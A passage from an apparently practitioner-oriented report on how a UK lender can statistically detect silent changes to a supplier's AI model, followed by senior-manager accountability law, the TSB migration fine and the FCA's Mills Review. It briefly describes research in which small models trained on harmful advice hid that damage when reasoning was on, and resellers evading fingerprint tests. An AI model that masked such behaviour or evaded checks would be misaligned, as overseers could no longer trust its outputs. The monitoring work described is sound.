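5. It shuffles all 500 answers into two random batches, recalculates the distance, and repeats this many times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the lender concludes that the service has changed.

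In simulations, Gao and colleagues altered models in ways a supplier might, for example by storing the weights less precisely to save money. With ten answers per prompt, their test for such changes had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it typically detected a real change about three times in four. It was much less likely to detect the smallest loss of precision. They then audited 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 gave answers detectably different from those produced by the weights Meta had published.

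The researchers could use Meta's published weights as a reference. The lender's supplier keeps its weights private, so the lender has to compare the model's current answers with answers it collected before the change. It also can't use the rank-based test that *DiFR* (2025) describes, because that test requires a copy of the model on the tester's own computers.

### Cheaper checks that can run every hour

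A model gives every possible token a probability before choosing one. Some suppliers will return the highest of these probabilities, usually as logarithms, along with the answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) sent models the single letter "x", asked for a one-token reply, and recorded the probabilities. These vary a little between requests, so the paper averaged them over several requests. It then measured how far the averages had moved, and used the same kind of shuffling to decide whether the movement was more than chance.

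One method detected changes as small as a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, against $146 for a test that compares batches of answers. Researchers used the method to monitor 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. They found none in the 19 OpenAI services they tracked, which is mildly reassuring about pinned versions. They couldn't confirm most of the changes. Of the four suppliers they asked, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those said it made changes regularly.

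In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found a way to detect changes without token probabilities, which only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned. They set the model's randomness to its minimum, so that it should always choose the most probable token, and looked for prompts on which its first token still varied. On such a prompt, two tokens are almost exactly tied for most probable, and even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie. If a model that used to alternate between "yes" and "no" now always answers "yes", it has probably changed.

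Most services had prompts like this, and finding them was cheap. The researchers checked 53 services daily for 23 days, collecting three answers to each of five prompts, and found lasting changes in eight services. The host of one of these eight had announced that it was sending requests for an old Mistral model to an entirely different one. The method failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers couldn't see the first word the model produced.

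A third approach suits a lender that buys a model through a reseller. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked models to pick a letter, number or colour from a short list. Each model picks some options more often than others, so the pattern of its choices works as a fingerprint. The lender could compare the fingerprint of the model it gets through the reseller with that of the developer's own service.

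| Method | What the customer needs | Reported cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing batches of answers | Text answers, and a batch saved before the change | Under $1 a test | Very slight loss of numerical precision |
| Tracking probabilities | A supplier that returns them | $0.14 a year, hourly | Changes that appear only later in an answer |
| Near-tied prompts | Control over randomness and a visible first word | $2.20 a year, hourly | Changes in services that hide the reasoning |
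| Fingerprint from simple choices | Text answers and a trusted service to compare | Under $0.05 for 250 requests | Swaps by a reseller that recognises the test questions |

The lender also needs permission to test. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reviewed nine model developers and found that the terms of six restricted benchmarking, or restricted competing uses in language that might cover it. A lender that tests its own message sorter is hardly competing with its supplier, but Cohere's terms, for example, prohibit access for benchmarking as well as for competitive purposes, so it would be sensible to get written permission. The paper also found that no developer gave outsiders a way to verify that the model it served was the one its safety reports described. The lender should record the model name returned with each answer, which is easy and may reveal that an alias now points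 to a different model, but it has only the supplier's word that the name is accurate.

### How many messages the lender has to test

The lender needs a regression test to find out whether its model now misses more bereaved customers, because none of these methods can measure that. The test should use realistic messages with known correct labels. The number of messages depends on how large a change the lender wants to detect and how often it is willing to be wrong.

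Suppose it wants to detect a rise in misses from 4% to 8%. It accepts a 5% chance of an alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of an alarm when misses really have doubled (the power). If it uses one sample of messages before the change and a separate sample afterwards, the number it needs in each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

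where p₁ is the old miss rate and p₂ the new one. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.04 and p₂ = 0.08, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.112 ÷ 0.0016, or about 550. All 550 must come from vulnerable customers, because a model can't miss a vulnerable customer in an ordinary message. The lender also needs some ordinary messages to see whether false flags are increasing.

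With only 100 messages in each sample, the lender would detect a doubling of the miss rate from 4% to 8% about one time in five. It would expect four misses before the change and eight afterwards, and chance alone often produces a gap that large. Detecting a smaller change, such as a rise from 4% to 6%, would take about 1,860 messages in each sample.

The lender's original 4% is itself an estimate. If staff found 22 misses among 550 messages, the true rate could plausibly have been between about 2.7% and 6%. A lender that checked only 50 messages before approving the system would know very little about how well the model originally worked.

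At the Gemini 4 Neon prices used earlier, running 550 messages through the model costs about $2.50, or $129 a year if the lender does it weekly. Most of the cost is staff time, because people have to write or anonymise the messages and agree on who counts as vulnerable. If two people each spend two minutes on every message, the work takes about 37 hours, most of it needed only once.

### Rerunning the same messages

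Most firms will rerun the same 550 messages each time instead of finding new ones. The formula above does not apply in that case, because it assumes two unrelated samples. A message that was hard for the old model will often be hard for the new one too, so the two sets of results are correlated. This makes a change easier for the lender to detect, provided it uses a test designed for paired results.

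The usual choice is McNemar's test, which counts only the messages that one run got right and the other got wrong. Suppose the first run missed 22 of the 550 messages and the second missed 44, including 30 that the first had caught (b). The second run also caught 8 that the first had missed (c). *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which uses the test to compare models, gives the calculation as (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c). Here the result is 21² ÷ 38, or 11.6. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so the lender has strong evidence that the model now misses more of these messages.

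The two runs disagreed on 38 of 550 messages, or 6.9%. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) approximates the smallest change that a paired test can reliably detect as 2.80 × √(share of disagreements ÷ number of messages). With 550 messages, this is 3.1 percentage points. To detect the full four-point rise, the lender would need only about 340 messages, which it could use both before and after the change. If the two runs' errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 11% of messages, and the advantage of reusing the same messages would disappear.

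The lender has to assume a value for this share to plan the test, because it can't know the share before the model changes. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) discusses this difficulty. A good first step is to run the whole set twice on the same day. The disagreements between the two runs show how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test and compares it to weighing the same object twice before trusting a scale.

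Kaplan also warns against counting paraphrases as separate cases. If the lender writes 100 messages and rewords each of them five ways, it has closer to 100 cases than 500, because a model that misses one version will often miss the others. The model's reasoning setting can also affect test results. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on harmful medical advice and found that its answers to other questions looked normal until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Kaplan altered these small models on purpose, but suppliers do change the reasoning setting, as Anthropic did in Claude Code. The lender should test with the setting its live system uses, and test again if that setting changes.

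A serious drawback of reusing messages is that the test will keep missing a change that affects only kinds of message the set doesn't contain. Replacing perhaps a tenth of the messages each quarter with recent examples would help, as long as the lender first runs the new ones on the current model to get a baseline.

### Too many alarms

If the lender tests weekly at the 5% level, it can expect 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 false alarms a year. About half will look like improvements. If the results are independent from week to week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. After a few false alarms, staff may start to assume every alarm is false.

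The simplest solution is for the lender to decide how many false alarms it can tolerate and set the significance level to match. One every two years means a level of about 1%. The 1.96 in the formula then becomes 2.58, and the lender needs about 820 messages in each separate sample instead of 550, or about 500 in the paired test. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole year down to 5%, the lender would have to set the significance level at 5% divided by 52, and each separate sample would grow to about 1,200 messages.

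Another method, which takes less work, is to follow every alarm with a second test on different messages. If the second test is also at 5%, the expected number of confirmed false alarms falls from 2.6 a year to 0.13, or about one every eight years. Two tests with 80% power will both detect a real doubling only 64% of the time, so the second should use more messages. The lender could also have staff read the ordinary queue more closely until the second result arrives.

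Checking after every message increases the risk of a false alarm. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a common practice in which software recalculates a test at the 5% significance level each time a new result arrives. This practice raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

Sequential tests limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, however often someone looks. In a simple version, the lender starts with a score of 1 and raises an alarm if it reaches 20. Each time staff check a new message from a vulnerable customer, they double the score if the model missed it and multiply it by 0.958 if the model caught it. These multipliers compare a miss rate of 8% with the baseline of 4% (8% ÷ 4% and 92% ÷ 96%). If the true miss rate is 4%, the multipliers average 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the miss rate has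 risen to 8%, the score reaches 20 after about 200 messages on average. The 5% limit depends on the baseline being right, so false alarms will be more common if the true rate was 5% all along.

### When a change matters

A firm that uses only the hourly checks will find many changes that make no difference to its customers. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between how much a service's answers had changed and how much its accuracy on programming tasks differed. On the medical exam, 12.2% of GPT-4's answers changed between March and June 2023, but its accuracy fell by only 4.2 points, because the model corrected some old mistakes while making new ones.

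The hourly check is therefore best used to trigger the regression test. A year of hourly checks costs less than one regression test, and the lender can run the full set of messages whenever a check raises an alarm, as well as on the weekly schedule. If the check finds a change and the regression test doesn't, the lender should write to its supplier but needn't switch the system off.

Statistical significance doesn't show whether a change matters. With enough messages, a rise from 4% to 4.3% would be significant even though it would mean only three more people a month, while with too few messages a doubling might not be significant. The lender should decide what it will do at each level before it sees the result, because it is harder to choose an honest limit afterwards. For example, it could decide to investigate at 6% and send every message to trained staff at 8%.

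A firm whose test finds no significant change should also report how large a change the test could have missed. Suppose the new run misses 10 messages that the old one caught and catches 8 that the old one missed. The estimated rise in the miss rate is 0.4 points, but the 95% range runs from a fall of about 1.2 points to a rise of 1.9. The lender can say that the model is unlikely to be missing more than 19 extra people a month, but not that nothing has changed.

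### Watching live messages

A fixed test can't show how the model handles messages the test leaves out, so the lender also needs to monitor live ones. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes live monitoring as a rule for when to raise an alarm, with a threshold that balances false alarms against delay. But the lender doesn't know the correct label for most live messages, and only one in ten comes from a vulnerable customer. It would have to read about 5,500 messages to find 550 new ones from vulnerable customers. Even the sequential test would require reading about 2,000.

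Some easier counts would have revealed both failures in the invented lender example. When the supplier moved the alias, total flags fell from 1,410 a month (960 correct and 450 wrong) to 1,280 (920 correct and 360 wrong). Chance would rarely move a month's total by more than about 70, so the drop should have prompted questions, even though nobody yet knew which flags were missing.

The tightened safety filter would have been harder to detect this way, because flags fell only from 1,410 to 1,370. But 40 messages a month now arrived without a label, up from none, so a simple alert for unlabelled messages would have gone off within a day or two. A firm would find it hard to explain why it didn't count its own system's errors, because counting them needs no statistics and no help from the supplier.

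Staff can provide the third count. If they answer messages in the ordinary queue themselves, the lender can give them a button marked "should have been flagged". Even if they notice only half of the missed customers, reports would rise from about 20 a month to 40, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Complaints from vulnerable customers and the time they wait for a reply are also worth tracking, but these change after customers have been harmed.

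Live numbers can change because customers have changed. A rise in interest rates, for example, might bring more messages about debt, and so more flags, with no change to the model. The fixed regression test helps to separate the two explanations. If flags rise but the test results stay the same, customers are the likelier cause. If both change, the lender should suspect the supplier or its own software.

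The lender should also monitor vulnerable customers separately, and perhaps bereavement, illness and debt each on their own. In Li's simulations, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a decline confined to one topic, but a monitor that tracked each topic did. Tracking more groups means running more tests, so each test needs a stricter threshold to keep false alarms down.

Many firms have a second AI model check the first one's work, which is cheaper than having people do it. But the checker's supplier can change it too. Li proposes keeping a fixed set of examples that people have labelled and having the checker mark them again at regular intervals. Because the examples stay the same, different marks mean that the checker has changed. With 200 examples, Li detected a real change of checker in 60 of 60 runs on one set of data and 50 of 60 on another.

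### Changes in tools and data

The hourly checks can't detect a change in the documents a model looks up if the prompts they use never cause it to look anything up. They also can't identify the cause of a change they do detect. Miao and colleagues say their test alone cannot distinguish a new model from a new search tool or hidden instruction.

The lender can narrow down the cause of a change by running each test question in two ways: with the tools off and a saved copy of the documents pasted into the message, and with the model searching as it normally would. If only the second set of answers changes, the tools or data are the likely cause. If both change, the cause is probably the model, its instructions or the software that runs it. The lender should also save the names and dates of the documents the model used for each answer, if the supplier provides them, or it may not be able to reconstruct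 what the model read.

A firm that buys a finished application usually can't turn off its tools, control its randomness or see any probabilities. The firm can still put its 550 messages through the application and compare the labels. It should ask the maker for a separate test account with the same configuration as the live one, so that invented customers don't end up in real queues.

### Faults that come and go

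All these tests work best when a change affects every message and lasts. Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 at first affected about 0.8% of requests, which would be four or five in a run of 550. Even if the model had missed all of them, the miss rate would have risen by less than a percentage point, far less than the test can detect.

In the worst hour, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. Even then, the lender's misses would have doubled only if the model on those servers missed 29% of vulnerable customers, and a weekly test could have detected this only if it ran during that hour. The lender could improve its chances of detecting such a change by sending about 80 test messages each day instead of all 550 on a Monday morning. It should also send them through the same account and connection as its live messages. Because the routing was sticky, a test from a different account could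 have shown no problem while the live system was getting many of its answers from the wrong servers.

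## TSB's failed IT migration and the manager who was fined

Even good tests will miss some changes. If a missed change puts the lender in breach of a rule, the regulator may investigate the senior manager in charge as well as the firm. UK regulators have published few decisions about managers and their technology suppliers. The most useful one concerns Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of TSB, a high-street bank. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, fined him £81,620 over TSB's move to a new IT system in 2018, which had gone badly wrong.

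### The duty of responsibility

The test is in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Section 66A, headed *Misconduct*, covers action by the FCA, and section 66B has almost the same wording for the PRA. A lender that takes deposits answers to both regulators, while one that only lends normally answers to the FCA. Either regulator can act against a person if four things are true:

1. The person was a senior manager of the firm at the time.
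2. The firm broke a relevant requirement, which includes the regulators' own rules.
3. The manager was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred.
4. The manager did not take the steps that someone in that position "could reasonably be expected to take" to stop the breach from occurring or continuing.

This is known as the duty of responsibility. In the earlier example of a complaint that sat in the wrong queue for nine weeks, the first two points are easy to establish. The third may be harder if one manager ran the complaints team and another bought the model. The FCA says in *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action*, part of its enforcement manual, that it will look at each manager's formal statement of responsibilities, as well as emails, minutes and how the firm worked in practice. More than one manager can be responsible for the same activity.

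The breach does not have to be serious. But the regulator must also be satisfied that action is appropriate in all the circumstances, so it is unlikely to act against a manager over one complaint answered a week late.

The regulator has to prove that a manager did not take reasonable steps. Parliament originally planned a "presumption of responsibility", under which managers would have had to show that they had taken them. Critics feared that this would put people off senior jobs, or lead them to demand more pay or insurance for the risk, according to Mondaq's *Individual accountability the senior managers and beyond*. The *Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016* removed the presumption and placed the burden of proof on the regulator from 10 May 2016.

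Managers are also protected because a finding by a court or tribunal does not bind a manager who took no part in the case. If a tribunal decides that the lender broke the Consumer Duty, that manager can still argue that the lender complied.

### What counts as a reasonable step

The FCA compares the manager with a competent manager in the same position at that time, with the same responsibilities and in the same circumstances. The PRA described a similar test in a 2018 statement, adding that it did not intend to apply standards retrospectively or with hindsight. So if a supplier changes a filter in December 2026, the regulators would compare the manager's actions with what a competent manager would have done by then, even if better tests become standard the following year.

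The FCA lists 18 considerations, and the PRA's 2018 statement has its own lists. Many concern general management, such as staff competence and handovers between managers. The ones below are the most relevant to a supplier changing its model.

| What the regulator considers | Regulator | Question for the lender's manager |
|---|---|---|
| Care in considering the available information, and a reasonable conclusion | FCA | Did the manager read the test results and act on them? |
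| Corroborating and challenging that information | FCA and PRA | Did anyone ask what the supplier's assurance was based on? |
| What the manager knew or ought to have known | PRA | Had the supplier published a warning or an incident report? |
| Delegating to a capable person and overseeing the work | FCA and PRA | Who ran the weekly test, and whom did they tell about an alarm? |
| Seeking an explanation or independent advice outside one's own expertise | FCA | Did the manager understand whether the model name was an alias? |
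| Dealing with a suspected problem promptly | FCA | How long did the faulty model keep sorting messages? |
| Setting priorities by a proper assessment of risk | PRA | Did this system get more attention than one that drafts marketing emails? |

Neither regulator treats its lists as complete, and the PRA said that its statement created no safe harbour, meaning that no set of steps guarantees protection. The FCA gives managers a little more protection. It will not act against someone for behaviour that it considers in line with its guidance at the time, even if it later changes that guidance.

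The PRA's 2018 statement also lists evidence the PRA might seek, including board minutes, minutes of other meetings, emails and telephone recordings. The regulator has the burden of proof, so a manager who kept no record is not automatically guilty, but their defence will depend on whatever emails and minutes survive. The PRA has since replaced the 2018 text with a new version of *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026), which took effect on 24 April 2026.

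### The conduct rules

In its *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2017), the FCA explained that it could discipline a senior manager under that duty, for breaking a conduct rule, or for being knowingly concerned in the firm's breach, and that it could combine all three. A manager who knew that the model was missing bereaved customers and left it running might be knowingly concerned. One who never checked would more likely face action under the duty of responsibility or for breaking a conduct rule.

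The conduct rules bind senior managers personally. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is under effective control and complies with regulatory requirements. Doyle Clayton's *How senior management in regulated finance can comply with dual regulation* explains that when they delegate, they must choose appropriate people and oversee the work. They must also tell the regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to be told.

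Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, the rule on compliance, overlaps heavily with the duty of responsibility. The main difference is that the duty applies only if the firm has broken a requirement, whereas the conduct rule is about what the manager did. As the rule is worded, a manager could break it by neglecting an important supplier even if the firm broke no requirement.

The FCA says it will discipline managers only if their conduct fell below a standard that was reasonable in all the circumstances at the time, not simply because something failed in their area. A manager who considered the available information with due care, reached a reasonable conclusion and acted on it is not in breach, even if the conclusion was wrong.

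The PRA fined Abarca under Conduct Rule 2, so its decision does not strictly apply section 66B. Both tests depend on reasonable steps, however, and the PRA would probably reason in much the same way under either.

### How the migration went wrong

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but continued to run on Lloyds's computers, as it was entitled to do until 2024. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in July 2015 and planned to move it to a UK version of Sabadell's own banking platform. Two Sabadell subsidiaries, together known as SABIS, would design, build and operate the new platform. Abarca had run one of them before joining TSB in October 2015, and at TSB he was responsible for the relationship with SABIS.

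SABIS had no experience of managing a large number of UK subcontractors, but it relied on 85 for the TSB project. Once TSB had moved its customers' data, returning to the Lloyds system would be practically impossible.

TSB moved a few services early, including its mobile app, cash machines and fast payments, and all had problems. In October 2017 Abarca and other executives reported that some incidents came from faults that testing had not found, and that recovery had been too slow. By then TSB had postponed the main move from November 2017 to 2018.

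The new timetable slipped too, and TSB began running some tests in parallel that it had meant to run one after another. It also cut back an important test. The platform had two data centres, which were supposed to work at the same time so that key systems would survive if one failed, and TSB had planned to test them together. In the weeks before the move, SABIS proposed testing only one, and TSB agreed informally. TSB's IT staff saw this as a purely technical matter, so they did not record the decision or take it to the committee responsible for testing.

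The two regulators differ slightly on how much this mattered. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2022) to TSB concluded that the full test would probably have found a fault that later made online and mobile banking unavailable at times. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2022) says only that TSB lost an opportunity to find some of the faults.

The move took place over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data transferred successfully, but many customers could not use online or mobile banking. They phoned instead and overloaded the lines, or queued in branches whose systems were slow. The failures affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not return to normal until 10 December. By April 2019 it had received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress.

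In December 2022 the FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million. According to the Bank of England, the total would have been £69.5 million if TSB had not settled.

### A letter about the future

The case against Abarca, set out in the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), was largely about how he satisfied himself that SABIS was ready. On 5 April 2018 SABIS sent him a letter confirming its readiness. In it, SABIS reported some test results and said it felt comfortable that the remaining tests would reveal no cause for concern. SABIS also mentioned written confirmations from three of the four subcontractors it considered critical, which it had requested only the day before. The fourth confirmation arrived on 10 April. All but one of these documents came with caveats about unfinished tasks or tests.

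On 17 April Abarca signed a statement for the board. Its only paragraph on SABIS repeated the supplier's expectation that it would be ready and ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." TSB had stored the letter in an electronic data room but left it out of the board's papers. The board gave its approval the next day.

The PRA found that SABIS's letter and the subcontractors' confirmations were partly statements of good intention or expectation, when Abarca needed facts about completed work. He knew some tests were unfinished when SABIS wrote the letter, but did not ask for an updated letter when the tests ended on 17 April. He also relied on the subcontractors' answers without checking whether SABIS had assessed them critically.

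The PRA's other main criticism was that Abarca never ensured that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after the early services had problems. TSB had instead been reassured by the expectation that the platform would mature before the main migration. By February 2018, TSB also knew that SABIS had not finished developing its system for managing its own suppliers. The contracts with those suppliers met the PRA's outsourcing rules, but the PRA said that Abarca could not simply rely on that, because a firm's actual oversight has to match the contract.

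The memorandum recommending TSB's move ran to 972 pages, and outside consultants had produced more than 40 reports. But TSB's list of 22 programme risks did not change after December 2016, and it never explicitly included the risk that SABIS would fail to deliver what TSB needed. Some internal reviews described the programme's position only on a particular date, and nobody appears to have discussed that limitation with the board at crucial points.

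A better letter might not have prevented the failures. SABIS finished its remaining tests before the board's decision, and its next letter might have been just as confident. At least one serious fault was in the way the two data centres worked together, which nobody had tested. The PRA did not list the decision to reduce that test among Abarca's personal failings. It concluded that his failings contributed significantly to the disruption, but did not explain in detail how better assurance would have changed the outcome.

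The objection is weaker than it looks, because the breach that Abarca should have taken steps to prevent was TSB's poor supervision of SABIS. Asking harder questions would have reduced that breach, whatever the answers. In the case of the lender's late reply to a complaint, the relevant steps under the duty of responsibility are those that could have helped the lender to reply within eight weeks. Counting unlabelled messages could have helped, but another reassuring email from the supplier probably could not. But a manager accused of failing to supervise the supplier would need to show what questions the firm asked.

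### What the PRA accepted in his favour

The PRA acknowledged that Abarca had been instrumental in postponing the migration in 2017. It accepted that he and TSB believed throughout that they would not go ahead until the bank was ready. It did not find that he had acted deliberately, recklessly or dishonestly, and found no evidence that he had profited. He co-operated with the investigation and had a clean record.

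The PRA started with £116,600, which was 15% of the manager's annual income of £777,357. It decided that his co-operation and record did not justify a lower figure. The only reduction was the standard 30% discount for settling early.

The PRA found that Abarca's conduct "fell outside the range of reasonable responses" for a chief information officer in his position. This wording should reassure other managers, because a range implies that several decisions could have been acceptable and that a manager does not have to find the best one.

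The decision also carries less weight because Abarca settled. No tribunal tested the PRA's findings, and he saved £34,980 by agreeing to them. The notice is strong evidence of how the PRA interprets reasonable steps, but a tribunal that heard a full defence might not agree with all of it.

### From a planned migration to a silent update

The criticism about reassessment applies most directly to the lender. Suppose it had approved one of Anthropic's models in June 2025 and then, in September, read the company's account of three faults in its systems. The manager would have learned that answers under a pinned name could get worse for weeks before the supplier found out why, although the account would not have proved that the lender's own messages were affected. A competent manager would probably have had the regression test rerun and asked whether the lender could have noticed such a fault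 itself. Dismissing the faults as already fixed would be uncomfortably close to TSB's view that its platform would mature.

Suppliers' general statements about stability are also a poor substitute for facts. Google's assurance that stable models "usually don't change" may be true, but the lender can't tell from it whether anyone changed a filter last week. The lender could ask the maker of its complaints-handling package when it last changed the model, instructions or filters, what it tested afterwards, and whether the tests included messages from vulnerable people. The answers would need dates because they become outdated. SABIS's letter was 12 days old when Abarca vouched for it, and Google redirected requests for one stable model to another 56 days after releasing it.

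The data centre decision closely resembles the setting in the lender's software that put unlabelled messages in the ordinary queue. A programmer may have chosen that setting quickly and thought of it as purely technical, but it determined who first read the messages of forty people a month. A senior manager cannot review every setting, but can ask what happens to a customer when the model returns nothing, and have someone write down the answer and the reason for it.

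The comparison is weaker on advance warning. TSB chose the date of its move and could have delayed it again, so Abarca had an obvious moment to demand evidence, which the lender's manager does not have. It would be unreasonable to criticise that manager for failing to stop an unannounced change, and the TSB decision does not support doing so. A regulator would have to look at what the manager did before the change, such as choosing between an alias and a pinned version and setting up tests, and at what happened once there were signs of trouble.

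The word "continuing" in the statutory test matters at that point. Suppose the supplier tightens its filter on a Monday morning and the lender's alert for unlabelled messages goes off on Wednesday. If the manager has those messages sent to trained staff the same day, the model will have missed about three people, compared with about 120 if the manager waits for a committee that meets three months later. The change was equally unexpected in both cases, but the manager who waited allowed the problem to continue.

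The lender also has much less influence over its supplier than TSB had. SABIS belonged to the same group as TSB, and TSB was its main UK customer for the platform. A lender that pays $45 a month for a model is unlikely to get a personal letter from its supplier. The test refers to a person in the manager's position, so it should take this limited influence into account. However, TSB agreed to go without full design documents for its new platform, and the FCA concluded that this made testing more important. By the same reasoning, a lender that cannot see how its supplier's system works should test it more carefully or use it for less sensitive tasks.

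Unlike TSB, which could not return to its old system, the lender can go back to having people sort its messages. Sorting 10,000 messages a month at a minute each would take about 167 hours, roughly the work of one full-time employee. With such an affordable alternative, the lender would struggle to justify leaving a faulty model in place while the supplier investigates. But the lender misses only forty customers a month, whereas TSB's failure disrupted banking for 1.9 million people. The FCA considers whether disciplinary action would be proportionate to an individual's misconduct, and it may well decide to fine the firm rather than the manager, or simply have the firm put things right.

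### Few later decisions

There is still little case law besides TSB. The FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers on 27 April 2022, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, and the law firm expected more fines within two years. The second case about reasonable steps under the senior manager conduct rules involved Iain Hunter, the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank, who at various times also did some or all of the work of the chief risk officer and chief financial officer. The case did not concern a technology supplier.

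The PRA assessed Hunter's performance in each role separately. In *Former chief executive of bank fined for failing to take reasonable steps*, A&O Shearman concluded that responsibility for problems with systems and controls is unlikely to rest with a single senior manager. At the lender, the technology manager might have to explain why nobody tested the model, and the customer service manager might have to explain why nobody noticed that bereaved customers were receiving payment reminders. Abarca shared responsibility for the outsourcing rules with another senior manager, but his part clearly included SABIS.

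### The 2026 reforms

The government and regulators are making the senior managers regime less burdensome. According to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), Parliament put detailed requirements into legislation after the financial crisis, when confidence in financial regulation was low. The first phase of reform, which the regulators announced on 22 April 2026, deals mostly with administration. The reforms listed in the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) include changes to criminal record checks, cover for absent managers, statements of responsibilities and the "other overall responsibility" category to which Abarca belonged. Firms also have 20 business days instead of seven to update a public directory of staff, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators final policy on reforms to the SMCR*. Most changes took effect on 24 April, and some FCA reporting changes followed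 on 10 July.

None of this changed the reasonable steps test in sections 66A and 66B. The PRA explained in *PS12/26* (2026) that the first phase contained only changes that did not need legislation. Simpler statements of responsibilities could still have a small effect on a case, because they are part of the evidence of who was in charge.

The second phase needs legislation. The government announced an Enhancing Financial Services bill in the King's Speech on 13 May 2026, and Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6* links it to the same aim of reducing administration. Only legislation of this kind could change the test itself, so a firm that relies on the present wording should follow the bill.

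### Australia and Ireland

Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension trustees since March 2025. Managers' duties include taking reasonable steps to prevent a material breach of certain financial laws. The Act briefly describes reasonable steps, which include appropriate risk controls, safeguards against inappropriate delegation, and procedures for finding and fixing problems. A manager who falls short mainly risks disqualification and the loss of deferred pay. Because the breach must be material, one late complaint would probably not be enough to put a manager in breach of this duty. In the UK, by contrast, the seriousness of the breach affects only whether the regulator chooses to act.

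Ireland's test is closer to the UK's. Since July 2024, senior executives at banks, insurers and some investment firms have had to take any steps that are reasonable in the circumstances to stop their firm from breaking its obligations in the areas they run. The Central Bank of Ireland can fine an individual up to €1 million. The regime does not yet cover non-bank lenders, so if the invented lender operated in Ireland and took no deposits, its managers would have to meet the general conduct standards but would not have this duty.

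## How the UK financial regulator applies the test to AI

The fine on Abarca concerned ordinary banking software and a migration that TSB had scheduled itself. An AI supplier can change its model after the manager has approved it, without the manager knowing when. During 2026, MPs and firms pressed the FCA to explain what "reasonable steps" means for a manager in that position. The FCA maintains that the existing rules are enough and has published examples instead of new rules.

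### The questions of January 2026

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, the MPs who scrutinise the Treasury and the financial regulators, reported on AI in financial services. It recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year, including on senior managers' accountability for harm that AI causes, according to a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins republished as LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026).

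FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders* reports that David Geale, an executive director of the FCA, told the committee that individuals were "on the hook" for such harm. But a manager still has to decide whether to test a supplier's model every week or once a year.

In his speech *The FCA's long term review into AI and retail financial services* (28 January 2026), Sheldon Mills, who was leading a review of AI for the FCA's board, asked what reasonable steps look like when a model "updates weekly", includes components the firm doesn't directly control, or behaves differently as soon as new data arrives. He said the current rules date from a time when systems changed occasionally, models behaved predictably and responsibility clearly lay within the firm.

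FD Capital presents the question as the FCA acknowledging the problem. That is fair, but Mills was inviting firms to send him evidence, and he said twice in the same speech that the FCA's approach was not changing. A manager could not have taken the question as a sign that the test would become easier.

Suppliers announce version changes less often than "weekly". OpenAI moved its "chat-latest" alias four times between June and November, at intervals of six to nine weeks. Filters, routing and hidden instructions may change more than once a week, and customers usually have no public log to check. A lender that pinned its version would have dealt with the version changes but still faced these other changes.

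### What the Mills Review found

The FCA published the finished review on 6 July. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) drew on 140 written submissions and concluded that the regulatory framework "remains sound". No firm had argued for changing how senior managers are held accountable, but firms wanted to know how to comply as they automated more of their work.

Mills expected the difficulty to grow as the system became more autonomous, and he measured autonomy by what the human still does. The examples in this table come from the invented lender.

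| Human's role | What the AI does | Example at the lender | Mills's view of the senior managers regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Serves as a tool | An employee asks a model to shorten a letter | Works well |
| Collaborator | Works alongside a person | An employee and a model draft a reply together | Works well |
| Consultant | Recommends, and a person decides | A model suggests a label and an employee confirms it | Works well, if people really challenge the output |
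| Approver | Prepares an action for a person to authorise | A model draws up a repayment plan for sign-off | Accountability is clear, but oversight is harder |
| Observer | Acts within limits while a person monitors | A model sorts the messages and staff watch the totals | Human control is hard to show |

The lender's message sorter belongs in the last row, where Mills saw the most strain, because nobody confirms its labels before a message enters a queue. This is true even though the sorter is a simple system that few people would call autonomous. A far more capable model that only drafted letters for staff to rewrite would belong near the top.

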